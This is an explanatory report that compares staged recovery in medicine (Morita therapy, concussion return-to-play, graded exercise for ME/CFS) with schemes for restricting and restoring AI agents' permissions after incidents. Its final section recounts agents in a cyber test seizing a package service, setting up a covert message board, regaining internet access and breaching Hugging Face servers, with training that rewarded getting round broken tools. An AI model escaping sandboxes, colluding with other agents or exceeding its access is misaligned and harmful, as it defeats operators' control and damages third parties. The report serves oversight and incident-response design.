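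But bed rest always came first, so it would get the credit for any relief patients felt at being admitted for a treatment they had asked for. There was no control group, and Tanii and colleagues accept that they could not prove the treatment effective. All 19 patients interviewed near discharge described bed rest as helpful, but the researchers did not interview the people who had dropped out, who might have disagreed.

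Patients' scores at the end of bed rest were also a poor guide to their scores at discharge. The three patients who got worse during bed rest went from 16 to 25, from 27 to 29 and from 17 to 25, but left hospital with scores of 9, 0 and 12. If Jikei had required a better score before patients started work, it would have held back these three, who went on to improve.

After bed rest, six patients improved steadily and 13 improved with ups and downs. The second group more often described getting stuck in their own way of doing things and then changing it. The researchers think getting stuck may have been part of their recovery. This is a guess based on a few interviews, but a rule that sent patients back whenever their scores worsened would have applied to all 13.

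### Why hospitals gave up the classic form

In Japan, classic Morita therapy began to decline in the late 1980s, long before anyone tested the staging. Sansei Hospital in Kyoto, founded by one of Morita's close followers, closed in 2014, and Jikei stopped using the classic form in 2020.

Nakamura and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for the decline of classic inpatient Morita therapy. Few young therapists wanted to take on the round-the-clock work, no organised course taught the method, the long stays were seen as a burden on national health insurance, and many patients preferred a treatment in which they could talk. *Morita Therapy as a Treatment Approach for Adolescent Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2024 case report, describes outpatient conversation combined with a diary as the mainstream form today.

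Hospitals therefore did not base their decision to drop the stages on a trial showing that they failed. But they also lacked good evidence to justify the cost, because the early therapists had relied on their own judgment of who improved. Nakamura and colleagues do not name this lack of evidence as a cause of the decline, but it must have made the classic form harder to defend to an insurer.

In January 2026 the Guangxi E-commerce Enterprises Federation, a Chinese trade body, circulated a draft *Standard for Clinical Application of Morita Therapy in Inpatient Wards*. The draft prescribes three to five days of assessment, followed by about seven days of absolute bed rest, 20 to 30 days of work and 10 to 15 days of preparation for ordinary life. Staff may lengthen or shorten each stage by up to a fifth.

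Under the draft, staff would rate patients every week on their drive to act, their attitude to symptoms, their engagement with daily life and the quality of their work. But patients need no particular rating to leave a stage, and the draft has no rule for sending them back to an earlier one. It also sets hospitals a target of at least 85% of patients completing all the stages. A ward trying to meet that target would have a reason to move patients on even if they weren't ready.

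### Return to sport after concussion

Sports medicine has a staged return with much clearer rules. A concussion is a brain injury caused by a blow, and a second blow before it has healed is dangerous. *Consensus statement on concussion in sport* (Patricios, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that experts agreed on at a conference in Amsterdam in 2022. Athletes take it relatively easy for a day or two, though they can walk and do daily activities, and then work through six steps.

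| Step | What the athlete does | If symptoms return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily activities that do not make symptoms worse | Stop and try again the next day |
| 2 | Light, then moderate aerobic exercise | Stop and try again the next day |
| 3 | Sport-specific exercise alone, with no risk of a blow to the head | Stop and try again the next day |
| 4 | Harder training drills without contact | Return to step 3 |
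| 5 | Normal training with full contact | Return to step 3 |
| 6 | Normal play | Return to step 3 |

Each step typically takes at least 24 hours. During the first three steps, symptoms may increase by no more than two points on a ten-point scale, for less than an hour. Before step 4, the athlete must be free of symptoms and other signs of the concussion, including during and after exertion. A health professional then decides whether the athlete is ready for full contact.

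The rule for setbacks becomes stricter as the danger increases. Someone who gets a headache on an exercise bike has to wait a day, but a headache during training with the team means going back to exercising alone, even from step 6. The headache suggests that the brain has not recovered, and the next activity could involve another blow.

Doctors used to recommend much more rest. In the version agreed at Zurich in 2012, athletes began with physical and mental rest and were expected to wait until their symptoms had gone before starting to exercise. A trial that helped to change this, Thomas, Apps and colleagues (2015), *Benefits of Strict Rest After Acute Concussion*, studied patients aged 11 to 22 who had come to an emergency department within a day of the injury. The researchers told one group to rest strictly for five days and gave the other the usual advice of a day or two of rest followed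 by a gradual return to activity.

Of the 99 patients enrolled, 88 completed the study. The strict-rest group reported more symptoms over the next ten days, with an average total of 188 points against 132, and took longer to recover. The groups did about equally well on tests of thinking and balance. Both had reduced their physical activity by about a fifth, but the strict-rest group had spent less time at school and in after-school activities. Teenagers stuck at home may have had more time to notice their headaches. Morita expected patients left alone with a symptom to eventually stop noticing it, but the strict-rest patients, who admittedly had a very different condition, seem to have noticed theirs more.

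Early exercise also did well in a trial by Leddy, Haider and colleagues (2019), *Early Subthreshold Aerobic Exercise for Sport-Related Concussion*. They put 103 adolescents on a treadmill to find the heart rate at which symptoms got worse, and had about half of them exercise daily at 80% of that rate. This group recovered in a median of 13 days, against 17 for those who did stretching. Setting each patient's limit just below their measured tolerance is more precise than giving everyone the same period of rest.

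These trials support a short rest followed by an early, controlled return to activity. They do not show that six steps are better than four or that 24 hours is the right minimum; those details come from expert agreement. Still, a coach and a doctor who disagree about an athlete can look up the criteria for the next step, which Morita's patients and their families could not do.

### Graded exercise in chronic fatigue syndrome

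A staged return may go wrong in chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, though people have disagreed for years about whether it does. The characteristic feature of the illness is post-exertional malaise, in which activity makes symptoms worse out of proportion to the effort, often hours or days later. A staged programme for these patients is an attempt to lift a restriction imposed by the illness rather than by a doctor.

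Graded exercise therapy starts from a level of activity that the patient can manage and gradually increases it. Its developers thought that inactivity had made patients physically unfit, that this kept them ill, and that gradual exercise could reverse the process. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, recommended the therapy in its 2007 guideline for people with mild or moderate illness. Once patients could sustain light exercise on five days out of seven, they might lengthen it by up to 20%, for example from a five-minute walk to a six-minute one.

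The largest trial, PACE, included 641 patients. In *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy, and specialist medical care for chronic fatigue syndrome*, White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011) reported that after a year, patients given graded exercise as well as specialist care were doing moderately better than those given specialist care alone, with fatigue 3.2 points lower on a 33-point scale and physical function 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Critics objected that patients had rated themselves and knew which treatment they had received. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) also found that graded exercise's advantage in recovery rates was no longer significant under the definition of recovery in the trial's original plan.

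In its 2021 guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, NICE reversed its position and told clinicians not to offer programmes that use fixed increases in activity, such as graded exercise therapy. The committee rated the trial evidence as low or very low quality, partly because many trials had not required patients to have post-exertional malaise. It also gave weight to patients' accounts of getting worse after the therapy. Fixed increases are particularly risky in this illness because a patient may take the next step before feeling the effects of the last one.

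NICE still allows some increases in activity. Patients who feel ready may follow a personal programme, which first reduces activity to a level that does not worsen symptoms and keeps it there for a time. They can then adjust it up or down. After a flare-up, they cut back, wait for their symptoms to stabilise, and set a new starting level, which may be lower than the old one.

White, Abbey and colleagues (2023) replied with a defence of graded exercise in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence in the NICE guideline for chronic fatigue syndrome and myalgic encephalomyelitis*. They argued that NICE had misdescribed the treatment, since therapists in the trials had negotiated increases in exercise with patients and taken symptoms into account. They also objected that NICE had preferred surveys and interviews to trial data when assessing harm. In PACE, two of the 160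 patients in each group had serious adverse reactions, whether they received graded exercise or specialist care alone. They added that the approach NICE now recommended had little trial evidence behind it. Barry, Kelley and colleagues (2024) rejected these criticisms on NICE's behalf and defended its review as thorough.

The defenders have a good case that the increases in the trials were not applied mechanically. But therapists still had to decide what to do when a patient got worse, and the theory behind graded exercise gave them a reason to see extra symptoms as a temporary effect of getting fitter, much as Kora told his patient that anxiety in bed was a good sign. A therapist who expects setbacks during recovery may be slow to recognise one that means the treatment should stop.

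### Criteria, waiting times and setbacks

An explicit exit criterion can still be the wrong one. The criterion in the 2007 guideline was whether the patient had managed the exercise, which someone could do on five days out of seven while the rest of their life suffered considerably. The concussion rules are stricter because an athlete must remain well during and after hard exertion before returning to contact. Morita's therapists considered both what patients did and how they felt, but they had no written standard that another therapist could use to check their decisions.

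Each step has to last longer than the delay before problems appear. A day may be enough for an athlete whose headache comes back during training, but a patient with ME/CFS could pass through three one-day steps before feeling the effects of the first. Morita's week of bed rest isn't based on a comparable calculation, and the Jikei scores don't establish that seven days was better than three or ten.

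How far to move someone back after a setback should depend on how much harm the next one could do. For most of the Jikei patients, a bad week in the garden was unpleasant and perhaps useful. A footballer with concussion symptoms could suffer another brain injury from a single tackle. It would be a mistake to copy Morita's tolerance of setbacks where the next failure could do serious harm, or to apply the concussion rule to every bad day.

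Longer restriction is not necessarily safer either. It left the young patients in the concussion trial with more symptoms, and researchers have hardly measured how isolation affects Morita's patients. A week in bed might be worthwhile if Morita's theory is right and bed rest is part of the cure. The steps after a concussion depend less on a theory of treatment, because much of the brain's healing happens with time and the later steps mainly check whether it has healed. If an agent does not change between stages, its operator is also using them as a check, and a stage used this way is worth the wait only if the original fault would show up in it.

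## How are an agent's permissions widened and narrowed today?

Companies already widen and narrow agents' permissions in steps, and several of the schemes they can copy have four levels, like Morita's four stages. These levels are tiers that apply to an agent at all times, whether or not it has had an incident. The schemes' designers mostly had new agents in mind. An operator whose agent has just done damage can still use such a scheme, but needs to know what it requires before the agent moves back up.

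### What an operator can restrict

An operator can adjust at least eight things separately. For the shop's refund agent, tight and loose settings might look like this.

| What the shop restricts | Tight setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Today's refund requests | All customer records |
| Writing | Drafts in a separate folder | Any customer record |
| Network access | None | The whole internet |
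| Credentials | A key that expires after each job | A permanent key to the payment account |
| Spending | £50 a day | No limit |
| Delegation | No contact with other agents | Free to give other agents work |
| Running time | Ten minutes each time staff start it | Day and night |
| Human approval | Every refund | No refunds |

The last of these sets the agent's autonomy rather than its permissions.

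Some settings have to be assessed together. An agent that can read every customer record cannot leak them if it has no network access and no way to send messages, but it could if it had a web browser. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a further difficulty with agents that operate a whole computer and browser, because they can do anything a person could do there. The shop might remove such an agent's payment tool and forget that it can still log in to the bank's website.

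Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that open accounts, and they often keep working after the job is done. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential for that month alone. The credential sets out which employee records the agent can use, which expense claims it can accept and how much money it can transfer. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details. If the agent went wrong in March, its credential would not work for the April payroll, even if nobody remembered to cancel it.

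An agent that gives part of its job to another agent may pass on permissions too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that the first agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part, such as permission to read certain rows of a database without changing them. The shop would also have to stop an agent that has lost its payment permission from asking another agent to make the payment.

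Approvals also differ in how long they last. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files without approval. According to IMDA, it needs approval to change a file, which lasts only for the session, but approval for a system command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can require new approval if a familiar command reappears with a suspicious addition. An operator narrowing an agent's permissions after an incident therefore has to look for old approvals that are still in force.

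### Why limits belong outside the agent

The shop could instruct its agent never to pay more than £50, or it could set up the payment system to refuse larger amounts. The instruction works only if the agent follows it, and the agent may misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow hidden text that contradicts it. IMDA therefore prefers fixed technical limits, especially for high-risk actions, though it accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, vary too much for fixed rules to catch.

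A check built into the agent's software is better than an instruction, but whatever crashes or corrupts the agent may disable the check too. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has checks both inside and outside the agent. The inside checks are quick filters for known attack phrases, passwords in a tool request and destructive commands. AWS treats these only as a first pass.

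A gateway between the agent and its tools makes the binding decision on each action. It blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule forbidding an action overrides any rules permitting it. It also leaves forbidden tools off the list the agent receives, because an agent is unlikely to call a tool that isn't listed.

However, a gateway controls only what passes through it, so it would not have affected the internet connection that Kimi K3's testers left open. A rule that permits refunds under £50 also cannot determine whether a particular customer is owed one.

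### AWS's four tiers

Every new agent in the AWS scheme starts in the lowest tier, no matter how well it did in testing. It moves up by scoring well at work, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to move up into it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
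| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

The score is a weighted average of five measures over the agent's last 50 actions. Suppose the refund agent scores 90 on everything except safety, where it scores 60.

| Measure | What it covers | Weight | Agent's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
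| Accuracy | Completing tasks correctly | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Safety | Keeping to its limits and permitted tools | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| Consistency | Using tools predictably | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Compliance | Reasoning before acting and respecting guardrails | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Efficiency | Avoiding needless retries and waste | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
| Total | | 100% | | 84 |

This agent's average alone would qualify it for the trusted tier. An agent that scored zero on safety and 100 on everything else would also qualify, because its average would be 80. AWS prevents this with a separate minimum safety score, called a floor. An agent that falls below the floor moves down regardless of its average. AWS gives no figure for the floor, so the shop would have to decide whether 60 was too low. If staff reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70.

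Promotion is slow because the agent has to keep its score above the entry level for the whole 50-action window. The agent is demoted immediately if safety drops below the floor or the system detects a prompt injection, but AWS does not specify by how many tiers.

The five-point gap stops an agent from flipping between tiers. An agent needs 76 to enter the trusted tier but can stay there at 71, so one scoring 70, 72, 70 and 72 doesn't change tier every time, as it would without the gap. Agent Control Plane's *agent graduation ladder*, an open-source scheme that also uses the last 50 results, applies the gap to demotion instead. Its "Advisor" level starts at 70% accuracy, and an agent loses that level only after falling two percentage points below the minimum. Both versions prevent flipping, but AWS is stricter about promotion.

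The window is measured in actions rather than days, and a busy refund agent might complete 50 actions in a morning. A bad action drops out of the score after 50 more, so forty mistaken payments could disappear from the average within a day or two, before anyone found out why the agent made them. AWS stores a longer history of each agent's scores, but the promotion rule uses only the window.

Other parts of the design deal with faults in a new version of the agent. Any change to its instructions, settings or tools triggers tests, including attempts to trick it into leaking data. A single unauthorised tool call in those tests blocks the release. After release, the system mixes a few artificial cases with known answers into the agent's ordinary work and checks which tools the agent uses.

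When safety falls below the floor, the system also reinstalls the "last known stable version" of the agent, which AWS defines as the version that passed the tests. Taken literally, that definition could include the version that caused the incident, and an operator would then need to restore an earlier one.

AWS includes an emergency stop that blocks every tool, usually within seconds. It also gives a chain of agents only the permissions of its lowest-tier member, which would prevent a demoted refund agent from getting a more trusted agent to pay a refund for it.

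AWS designed this system around services it sells. It reports no results from the system's use, such as whether it reduced incidents, and presents the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template. It does not explain why accuracy should count for 25% or why the gap should be five points.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

AWS gives an agent one tier for all its work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a separate tier for each skill, so that an agent could write routine emails on its own but still need approval for refunds. The agent first observes without producing anything. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, and a person reviews every one. At the next tier it prepares work that takes effect once a person approves it, and at the highest it works alone under continuous monitoring.

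The rule for moving up depends mainly on how often people have to correct the agent. Its outputs for one skill are divided into consecutive groups of equal size, called windows. The correction rate for a window W is:

ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W ÷ all outputs in W

For the latest window, Wₜ, the agent moves up if and only if:

ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, and q(Wₜ) ≥ p, and H = 1

An agent is promoted only if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a set limit, τ. The share of its outputs that pass a quality check, q, must also reach a required proportion, p. The operator leaves out this condition if there is no validated way to score quality. A person must authorise the promotion and the system must record it (H = 1). Moving from observation to the sandbox requires only authorisation after a set number of sessions.

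Suppose each window contains 50 draft refunds, and staff correct 10, 7, 4 and then 1 of them. The correction rate falls from 20% to 2%, so with a limit of 5%, the agent meets both conditions on corrections. But an agent with no corrections in any of the four windows would not meet the rule as written, because its correction rate would not have fallen.

After an incident, the improvement condition could become too easy to meet. If staff corrected 40 of the 50 drafts in the bad window, almost any later window would look better. The decision to widen the agent's permissions would then depend mostly on the limit on the remaining correction rate.

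Weber and Taneja have the system demote a skill automatically when its correction rate passes a second limit, or when the system becomes too uncertain about inputs unlike those it has seen. They use a rate so that ordinary mistakes do not repeatedly change the skill's level. But one disastrous payment among 50 good ones would barely raise the correction rate, so an operator would need another rule for serious single failures.

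They also acknowledge a weakness in counting corrections, since a low rate may mean either that the agent is doing well or that its reviewer has stopped reading carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewers, including by occasionally planting errors to see whether anyone catches them. This would be useful after an incident, because a reviewer who missed the original problem may miss it again.

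The pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts in each part. One language model wrote the answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on qualities such as tone, accuracy and safety. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system used material prepared from a professional's past work. The average fell to 0.930 on questions about a new topic, then returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals and describe the pilot as an illustration. No agent moved up a tier during the pilot, so it did not test promotion, either in normal use or after an incident.

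### How quickly and how widely to demote

Other recent schemes also make demotion faster than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before an agent leaves its lowest tier, five before it leaves the second and eight before it enters the fourth. A critical error moves the agent down immediately. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval, including when the team no longer has enough people to check the agent's work. That last provision is sensible because an agent may need tighter limits even when its performance has not changed.

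*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also makes demotion automatic after a verified incident. Verification protects an agent from losing access over a false alarm, but it can take time. Some of OpenAI's incidents came to light only weeks after they happened. An operator could remove the permission as soon as it suspected an incident, then decide the agent's tier after checking.

The breadth of a demotion also matters. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which too many failures on one type of problem reduce the agent's autonomy for that type alone. This keeps the agent useful elsewhere and is a good response if the agent lacks a particular skill, but it is risky if the fault is in the underlying model.

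An agent can also get worse without anyone intending to change its behaviour. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, repeats earlier tests and automatically reduces an agent's autonomy if its results fall outside a set limit, for instance after a model upgrade. This could catch the problem before the upgraded agent builds up a record of mistakes at work.

### Levels of autonomy and Singapore's framework

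AWS specifies when an agent should move between tiers, as do Weber and Taneja. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead defines the levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | How the refund agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff handle the refund and ask the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and the agent share the work, and staff can take over |
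| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks staff for advice |
| 4 | Approver | Staff deal only with obstacles and important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Staff can watch or switch the agent off |

These levels are descriptions rather than steps to earn. A shop could choose level 2 permanently so that its staff keep their skills. A better agent does not necessarily belong at a higher level. The three researchers worry that a misaligned agent at level 4 might take advantage of inattentive approvers to gain more autonomy.

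The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. The essay has no procedure for incidents, but the certificate rule would partly cover them. If a developer retrained an agent after an incident, the old certificate would lapse and the agent would need new tests. If the operator put the same agent back to work unchanged, the rule would not require new tests.

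*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels, and predicts that most real uses of agents will stay within the first three, where people still supervise the work. For many agents, restoration would therefore end well short of full autonomy. Morita's patients were all supposed to return to ordinary life, but a refund agent's restoration can succeed even if the agent permanently needs approval for large payments.

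Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. IMDA asks companies to consider how much damage an agent could do, whether they could undo it, and how likely the agent is to go wrong. It recommends introducing the agent gradually, starting with trained users, approved tools or low-risk systems, but doesn't set a single sequence of steps for companies to follow.

In one of IMDA's examples, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It used that period to build logging and other controls for the next group, which includes developers in other agencies. Wider access therefore depended on the controls being ready as well as on how the agents had behaved.

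Dayos, a company that sells business automation, sets its agent's autonomy by the type of work. The agent resolves about 60% of IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Hundreds of successful password resets would not qualify the agent to change security settings, because the two jobs involve different risks.

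### Moving back up after an incident

AWS describes no separate route for restoring permissions to an agent that has caused an incident. The agent would apparently regain them the same way a new agent gains them, though with a longer record. Weber and Taneja apply their ordinary promotion rule again and require a new human authorisation. This at least makes someone responsible for the decision, but the rule does not require that person to know what caused the incident.

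The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) comes closest to a special rule. It has four levels named after jobs. An Intern can only read and report, a Junior needs approval for every action, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal works independently within an agreed area. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so reaching the top takes at least 14 weeks. Any significant incident at the top level triggers automatic demotion.

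Each promotion also depends on performance, security checks, business value, the agent's incident record and approval from named people. For promotion to Senior or Principal, the incident record must include a completed root-cause analysis and proof that the repair worked, neither of which a clean score over 50 actions would provide.

However, the requirement does not apply to promotion from Intern to Junior, so an agent could start proposing actions again before anyone had explained the incident. That may be acceptable, since a person would have to approve each action. The framework requires adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) only for promotion to Principal, yet it lists automated refunds, within limits, as suitable work for a Senior. If a prompt injection had caused the forty payments, the shop would want that testing much earlier.

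The Cloud Security Alliance also describes a healthcare IT team that adopted the framework after an automated process with too many permissions nearly caused an incident. The team gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it recommend actions, each of which needed a person's approval. People approved more than 95% of the recommendations without changes. But this agent was not the system involved in the near miss, so the case is not evidence that an agent can safely return after it has misbehaved.

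Unlike most of the tier systems, Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* explains how to respond to an incident but not how to restore the agent's permissions afterwards. Under the workflow, staff shut down an agent after a critical incident, or make it read-only if possible after a somewhat less serious one. They then preserve the logs, reproduce the failure, find and repair the root cause, test the repair, and add a permanent test for the same fault. An operator could combine the workflow with a tier system, using the investigation to decide when the agent may start moving up the tiers.

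*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines promotion more strictly, as any change that allows at least one important action that was previously blocked. Raising the refund limit from £50 to £60 would count, as would removing an approval requirement. The evidence for a promotion must be current and uncontradicted, and it must apply to the agent as it will be after the change. Under this rule, the refund agent's good record before an incident would not automatically justify restoring its permission to make payments.

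In the same paper's experiments, an agent's authority shrank and then recovered, which is closer to restoration than anything in the Digital Apprentice pilot. The experiments did not test the gradual increase in authority that the promotion rule describes.

### What organisations have in place

Many companies have widened agents' permissions faster than these schemes would recommend. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. They have dropped some approvals, though they do not necessarily let agents do everything alone. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

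In the survey, 84% of respondents claimed to know how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The rest might struggle to complete the root-cause analysis that the Cloud Security Alliance requires. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only about a quarter chose a clear definition of what each agent may do, which ranked last. Limits and instructions built into the AI itself ranked near the top.

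Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations hesitate to restrict an agent because doing so might disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes." It may take an incident before anyone makes a complete list of what the agent can do.

Agents can already have considerable access. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents could write to collaboration tools, 40% to email and 25% to code repositories. Eight per cent let agents write to the systems that manage identities and logins, where a misbehaving agent could perhaps change its own access. Ninety-one per cent discovered what an agent was doing only after it had acted.

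*Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (SecureWorld, 2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had restricted their agents to that level of access. According to Cequence, the security company that commissioned the survey, the rest relied on broad permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

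SecurityBrief UK reports that 34% in the same survey checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act. If a company checks only when it first issues a permission, the agent may still be able to use that permission after the company revokes it. The survey also found that 31% of agent trials had been paused indefinitely or abandoned, and some of those agents may still have working credentials.

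Many companies are also poorly prepared to repair the damage agents cause. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of 804 executives at large companies that used agents. Ninety-eight per cent of the companies had had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Only 30% had thoroughly tested ways to reverse an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover every agent or type of incident. A company with these gaps has good reason to restore write access slowly.

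Respondents to these surveys described their own organisations, and security vendors funded or supported at least two of the surveys. The exact percentages warrant some caution, especially the 98%, which depends on what respondents considered disruptive. The gap between confidence and practice is harder to dismiss, because the same respondents reported both.

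## How did OpenAI restore access after its agents breached Hugging Face?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice withdrew its agents' access and then began restoring it. The first restoration took two days, and the breach of Hugging Face followed within a week. The second began after 20 July and was still incomplete in September. Both involved OpenAI's internal research systems, not its customer products.

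### Two days in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the agents fetch it through Artifactory, its internally hosted package service. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

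Late on 4 July the package service crashed under the volume of agent activity, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they put a rebuilt version online, blocked the known weaknesses, stopped giving new jobs a shared login, and limited the requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July.

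The repair had some effect at first, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had unauthorised internet access again. They found working logins for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July. Over the next three days they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board during this period, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

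OpenAI did not notice the breach while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an intrusion into its own network. While investigating, they found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face.

### What the repair left unchanged

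The July repair addressed how agents had taken over the package service, but not why they had tried. OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research model it never planned to release, while agents were already using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. In some training tasks, the model earned a reward after getting around a broken or missing tool, which fits Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI later analyzed one training run and found that this kind of probing had increased as the run went on.

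Rebuilding the service wiped the message board but could not remove what the model had learned. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new board by a different method. Agents running the same model had also helped take over the service in June, during the same test. OpenAI had therefore returned a model to the job in which it had misbehaved, with a repaired version of the service it had misused. OpenAI reports no retraining in between.

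The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, wrote on 8 August that the model being in training was probably the key to what had gone wrong. The evidence OpenAI published later that month supports him, but OpenAI also blames tasks that may have been impossible, the models' persistence and the influence of other agents' messages. The company calls the incident an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but agents had been misusing the package service since May.

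In late May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the package service as a message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they decided what to repair without evidence the company already had that the problem went beyond a few weaknesses in one service.

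The tests also resumed on a very large scale. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. OpenAI does not describe a smaller trial beforehand. In Morita's terms, this resembled sending a patient from bed straight to a full-time job. Starting with a few hundred agents might have revealed the problem before so many could join in, but only if somebody had been watching. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but acknowledges that it was not running on these tests.

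### What OpenAI withdrew after 20 July

The second withdrawal was much broader than the one on 5 July, when OpenAI took one service offline. This time it assumed that other services and models might have the same problem. It blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed the package service from the research environment. At first, it also denied every job there outbound network access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet.

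OpenAI took several days to withdraw the main research model. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found one more version from the family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. An operator may need more than a week to find every copy of an agent it has decided to withdraw.

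In an update to its first announcement of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. It later moved the stored versions to a restricted location and removed the available copies from their previous location. As far as is known, OpenAI has not restored the model. Because the model was an internal prototype with few users, keeping it out of use disrupted the company much less than withdrawing a product would have.

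The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The agents in the test ran it with reduced safeguards, and customers kept their access to the normal version. In early tests that it designed and ran itself after the incident, OpenAI found that the model was far less likely to compromise outside systems when it had the instructions and supporting software used in the company's products. In some conditions, the likelihood fell by a factor of more than 100. These results gave OpenAI a reason to restrict the model's research use without withdrawing the product.

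### The staged return

OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code. It then reviewed the paused workloads (computing jobs such as training runs or tests) one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes before they could resume. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, because the pause was delaying that research too.

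Reinforcement learning took longer to restore. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results, so it may spend weeks using tools and can learn bad habits as well as good ones. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, then resumed on a small scale. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or restored |
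|---|---|
| 5 July | Takes the package service offline |
| 7 July | Resumes cybersecurity tests with the rebuilt service |
| 20 July | Blocks ExploitGym and begins broader restrictions on research |
| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the main model |
| 7 August | Announces a pause in work on Astra, its next model, that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reports the two-week training pause, with the largest run still on hold |
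| 26 August | Says some research is slowly resuming and some needs further upgrades |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | Says it is still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 25–26 September | Pauses training of its latest models again |

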